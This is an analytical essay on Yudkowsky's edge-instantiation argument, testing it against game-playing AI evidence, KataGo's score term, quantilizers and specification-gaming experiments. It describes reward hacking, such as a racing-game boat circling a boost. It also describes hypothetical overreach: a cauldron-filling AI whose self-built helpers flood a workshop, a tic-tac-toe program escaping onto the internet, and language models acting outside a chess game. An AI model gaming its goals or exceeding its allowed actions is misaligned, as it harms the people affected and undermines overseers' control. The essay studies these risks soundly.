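Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, makes an influential version of this argument in *Edge instantiation*. He claims that for most goals we might write down, the highest-scoring result is an extreme that looks weird to us. His example is an AI that learned the goal of making people smile from pictures of smiling faces. He predicts that a powerful enough AI with this goal would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. If the score is the number of faces, a kilogram of material scores higher as a million one-milligram faces than as 100 ten-gram faces, so the best size is the smallest that still counts as a face. Yudkowsky credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the general principle that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

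Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Belief in Intelligence*, is about predicting a stronger mind. He can't predict Kasparov's next move, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend can't predict any of the turns through the unfamiliar city but can predict that they will arrive.

Yudkowsky does not number his steps, but together these ideas make the following argument:

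1. The stated goal leaves out something people care about, and the system pursues the goal as stated.
2. More capable systems search a larger space of solutions and choose ones that people would not have considered. *(People cite games as evidence for this step.)*
3. People can't predict which solution the system will choose, but they can predict that it will score well on the stated goal.
4. The best-scoring solutions tend to push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme.
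5. Forbidding one bad solution, or asking only for a good-enough result, usually leads to another extreme.
6. A system that did no harm while it was weak can therefore do great harm with the same goal once it is strong.

Yudkowsky writes, "Advanced agents search larger solution spaces than we do", so he doesn't trust anyone to check in advance that the best solution is safe. A weak AI that seeks smiles might only be able to make people happy in ordinary ways, which would make its goal look safe.

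### Strange methods and extreme results

An atypical method is one that no human would choose. An extreme outcome is a result that is far from normal on something not included in the system's objective. A system can produce either without the other.

| | Ordinary outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical method** | An engine recaptures a piece and goes on to win | In a traffic simulation, a car stops before joining a highway, as any driver might, but never joins it |
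| **Atypical method** | AlphaGo plays move 37 and wins | A boat in a racing game circles endlessly to hit one boost and never finishes the race |

The boat is from the game CoastRunners. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists it among systems that maximized a score in ways their designers didn't want. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the score didn't require it to.

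Move 37 broke a rule that Go players learn as children, but the result was an ordinary win. If engines played more such moves as they got stronger, they would move down the left-hand column of the table, where the moves become more unusual but the outcomes stay ordinary. The argument's conclusion is about extreme outcomes, which are in the right-hand column.

Unusual moves and extreme outcomes are harder to separate outside games. A strange move on a Go board affects only the game, but a strange method in the real world can have side effects that people care about. If a passenger tells a driver only to reach the airport as fast as possible, the driver will probably get them there on time but may run red lights on the way. A system that uses more unusual methods may therefore cause more unforeseen harm. However, ordinary actions can also lead to extreme results, as with the car that never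 joins the highway, and someone who watched only for unusual actions would miss such cases.

### Objections to the use of games as evidence

Several reasons to doubt the comparison appear in works with other purposes, including Yudkowsky's own.

The rules of a game define every option in advance. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, writes that a beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but "the novice knows the chess program won't suddenly reach out and upset the board". In a small enough game, greater intelligence stops mattering, since even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Real tasks are much more open. Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky published the article, summarizes his view that people can accomplish a real-world aim "in a *lot* of different ways".

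Yudkowsky replies that "every game and every computer is embedded into the extremely complicated real world". He imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a stranger to punch its opponent. Some language models asked to beat a chess engine have acted outside the game. But AlphaGo's program let it choose only among legal moves, so its games are not evidence of what a system does when it has other options.

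Another objection is that the goal of a game is exact, while for many other tasks, as Carey notes, the best available goal is "only a rough approximation" of what the designer intends. Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov depends on this exactness, since "within the confines of the chess board, I know Kasparov's motivations". All we can predict about a strong player is that it will achieve its own goal. Its skill is good for us if that goal is exactly what we want but could be harmful otherwise, and we can't judge how harmful from a record of wins at chess.

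Search may also stay close to human play. Wu writes of KataGo's training that, without enough simulations, "the search usually does not deviate much from the policy prior". He was describing an obstacle to learning, not responding to Yudkowsky, but his observation suggests that a search with a prior learned from human play will rarely examine options that people never choose. Longer search and repeated training weaken this limit, and AlphaZero had no human prior.

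Surprising moves don't by themselves show skill. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises*, a reader quotes his remark that against a superior opponent, "the more the player's actual action surprises me, the more confident I become" of losing. The reader replies that an opponent who plays randomly is just as unpredictable, but their surprising moves make you more confident of winning. You need other evidence of the opponent's strength, such as past results.

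Yudkowsky accepts much of this in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He writes that an AI can be unpredictable because it searches options people find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than people overall. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms could be cases of this. The attacker that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is a good example.

### Points that a winning engine gives away

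Defenders of the argument have a better reply, from Go itself. The goal of winning leaves out the margin of victory, so an engine trained only on wins and losses gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by 50.

Suppose such an engine expects to win by about ten points and is choosing between two moves.

| Move | Chance of winning | Final lead if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.0% | 2 points |
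| Ordinary | 98.5% | 12 points |

A system that maximizes its chance of winning will play a safe move that gives up ten points to raise that chance by half a percentage point. A person watching might think the move was a mistake, but it is correct for that goal.

The same thing happens in another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which someone asks an AI to fill a cauldron. The AI scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring four buckets gives it a 99.9% chance of success, but it can raise that to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong, and this floods the workshop. The Go engine's goal is also all or nothing, and the engine also gives up something that doesn't count toward its goal to become slightly more certain of success.

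The engine's sacrifice of points is limited because it gains nothing by giving away more once that stops making the win safer, and it would lose the game if it gave away its whole lead. The cauldron example has no such limit, since nothing in the goal ever penalizes adding more water.

It isn't clear that stronger engines would give away more points. An engine that often makes mistakes in the endgame can benefit from giving up ten points for a simpler position. A perfect engine would evaluate both moves as wins, so its choice would depend on some other feature of the program. Yudkowsky describes a similar problem with AI systems that only look for a good-enough solution. If flooding the room and pouring four buckets are both good enough, any other part of the system that optimizes something, such as its use of disk space, could determine which one it chooses. A perfect Go engine might therefore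 win by half a point or by 50 for reasons its designers never considered.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo's developer dealt with this by adding the score to the program's goal. Besides +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, KataGo receives

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is its final lead and b is the width of the board, which is 19 in a full-size game. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead its network predicts. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones.

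Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point adds 0.02 in KataGo's units, so the score term can also be expressed in percentage points. With c = 0.4, one extra point on the board counts as much as about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of winning when the score is close to what KataGo expects. The next table applies the term to the two moves above, with an expected lead of ten points. To keep the example simple, it treats each final lead as certain, whereas KataGo averages over a range of possible scores.

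| Move | Chance of winning | Value of the score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.0 | −5.1 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary | 98.5 | +1.3 | 99.8 |

KataGo now chooses the ordinary move. Someone who cares only about winning might object, because that move gives a bigger lead but lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point.

The shape of the curve also helps keep KataGo from risking a nearly certain win for a larger margin. Suppose Wu had instead made every extra point worth the same 0.7 percentage points. From the same position, KataGo could take a gamble with an 80% chance of winning by 60 points and a 20% chance of losing by 10. Compared with a 99% chance of winning by 10, the gamble lowers the chance of winning by 19 percentage points but raises the average lead by 36 points, which would be worth about 24 percentage points. KataGo would take the gamble. With the arctangent, each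 extra point is worth less than the one before, so the same gamble gains only about 10 percentage points from the score term, and KataGo would not take it. The term can never add more than 20 percentage points, however large the lead. Wu writes that the term rewards "improving the score in simple and likely ways".

Yudkowsky warns that fixes can fail. He imagines telling a cauldron-filling AI not to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds a small helper, which builds more helpers, and the workshop floods anyway. A careless score term would have been a small example of the same problem, replacing one strange behaviour with a worse one. The term Wu used avoids this, so fixes don't always fail.

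Yudkowsky lists a goal that covers everything people value as one possible solution to edge instantiation. In Go, including the margin of victory in the goal took one extra term, and KataGo's network was already learning to predict the score. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do the same for human values, because he thinks they are too complex to write down in full.

KataGo's defences against the ring attack are less encouraging, because new attackers found variations that still worked. This fits the claim that blocking one solution leaves similar ones open, although programs trained to find these variations discovered them. When a goal is badly chosen, the system pursuing it may be the only one searching for the goal's flaws.

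### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit how hard a system optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed one method while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky also works. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her design, which she calls a quantilizer. It chooses an action as follows:

1. Start with a probability for each action, such as how likely a person is to take it.
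2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the stated goal.
3. Keep only the highest-ranked actions, up to a fixed share q of the total probability, such as 10%.
4. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability.

A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates people. As q gets smaller, it moves toward the best action that people take, but it never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as in the original distribution. Taylor uses this to show that the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the original distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If people take some disastrous action once in a million opportunities, a 0.1-quantilizer will take it at most once in 100,000.

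The same limit applies to good unusual moves. Move 37 had estimated odds of 1 in 10,000, so a 0.1-quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing it. MIRI acknowledges that agents less likely to use extraordinary strategies offer fewer benefits as well as fewer risks.

MIRI also thinks quantilizers could avoid a weakness of AI systems that only look for a good-enough solution. Such a system might build a second AI that optimizes as hard as it can, because that would be good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building such an AI has very low probability in its human-based distribution.

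In their chess, Go and Diplomacy experiments, Jacob, Bakhtin and their colleagues instead used a KL penalty to keep systems close to human play. The difference matters if the system's estimate of an action's value is wrong. In the earlier example, people play A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%, and the search values A at 0.50 and B at 0.52. The table shows how often each method plays C at different estimated values of C.

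| Estimated value of C | KL penalty with k = 0.03 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% | 1% |
| 1.00 | More than 99.9% | 1% |

If C is a terrible move but a flaw in the goal makes it look perfect, the KL penalty provides almost no protection. The quantilizer still plays C only once in 100 tries. Carey similarly shows that methods that add a reward for imitation to the ordinary reward can suffer arbitrarily severe losses if the ordinary reward is wrong.

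MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. A long series of choices is a problem because the limits on each move multiply together. Suppose a plan needs three moves, each of which a person plays 1% of the time, so a person would complete the plan about once in a million tries. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately on each turn can play each move up to ten times as often, or 10% of the time, so it could complete the plan once in 1,000 tries. That is 1,000 times as often as a person, and over 40 moves the factor would be 10^40, too large to be a useful limit.

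A quantilizer that chose whole games instead of single moves would keep the original limit, but it would need a good model of how likely people are to play any given full sequence of moves. Diplodocus may have had a similar problem in Diplomacy when it built strange plans out of fairly ordinary moves.

### Tests of staying near human behaviour

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed goal. He had between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts for each task. He ranked the attempts by the flawed goal and trained networks to imitate only the highest-ranked ones. He then compared these networks with one that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning system that maximized the flawed goal.

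| Task | Flawed goal | True goal | Quantilizer compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | Be as far to the right as possible | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Lean forward | Keep going and travel far | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

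In all three tasks, the system that maximized the flawed goal scored well on that goal but badly on the true one, where the quantilizers beat it. The quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper, so Carey overstates the result in saying that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks."

The theory didn't predict where quantilizers would do best. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when the unstated part of the goal can cause unlimited harm but only limited good, and when the human examples are good enough. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball met the first condition. Quantilizers did best in Hopper, probably because the people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to do better on the true goal. Carey shows that either imitation or full optimization would have a better guarantee if the unstated part could cause only limited harm but unlimited good.

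The game experiments with KL penalties don't show that staying close to human play prevents extreme outcomes, because the systems' goals were the ones their designers actually wanted. In language models trained on a flawed reward, a similar penalty did no more than stopping training early would have.

Both methods also need a good model of human behaviour. Chess and Go have millions of recorded games, but many tasks people might give a powerful AI have no such record. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. When a good human model exists, best-of-n sampling approximates a quantilizer. In the three-move example, drawing ten moves from the human distribution and playing the best gives C about 1% of the time and B about 98%, almost the same as the 0.1-quantilizer. The difficulty is then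 in building the human model, which has to be accurate about very rare actions.

That discussion was about a different proposal, to make AI systems risk-averse by valuing each additional gain less than the one before. KataGo's score term does this for points beyond the expected lead, so KataGo does not risk a nearly certain win to try for a huge one. This is a useful demonstration of the idea, but in a game where KataGo's designer knew exactly what was missing from the goal.

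*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* criticizes quantilizers for still ranking actions by a function that stands in for what people want, and tries to design agents without one.

### How well each step holds up

| Step | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The goal leaves something out | Supported outside games | Systems often exploited flawed rewards and tests; in Go, the clearest omission is the margin |
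| Stronger systems choose solutions people would not consider | Supported for some solutions; unsupported as a general trend | Superhuman engines find good moves that experts missed, but agreement with human moves mostly levels off or rises with strength |
| The solution is unpredictable but will score well | Supported in games | Engines beat professionals with moves that experts didn't expect, though KataGo still loses to the ring attack |
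| The best solutions push what is left out to an extreme | Supported in some cases; unsupported as a general rule | Larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of nine simulated cases; nobody seems to have tested the margin in Go across strengths |
| Fixes lead to another extreme | Untested for very capable systems | KataGo's score term works, while its defences against the ring attack only partly worked |
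| A goal that was harmless with a weak system becomes very harmful with a strong one | Untested at the scale Yudkowsky describes | A few simulations showed a sudden change for the worse as networks grew |

The argument that a strong optimizer with a flawed goal could cause an extreme outcome depends less on games than its supporters and critics often assume. Such an optimizer could cause that outcome through ordinary actions, so the argument could hold even if stronger engines played more like humans. Evidence that they play much stranger moves wouldn't show what happens to the things a goal leaves out.

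Researchers could measure unusual moves and extreme outcomes in one experiment. They could train a version of KataGo without the score term, start it from positions where it leads by about ten points, and vary its search budget. KataGo's model of human players would show how unusual its moves were, and the final scores would show how many points it gave away. If it gave away more points as it searched longer while its moves stayed ordinary, then unusual moves would be a poor warning sign of the problem that Yudkowsky describes.
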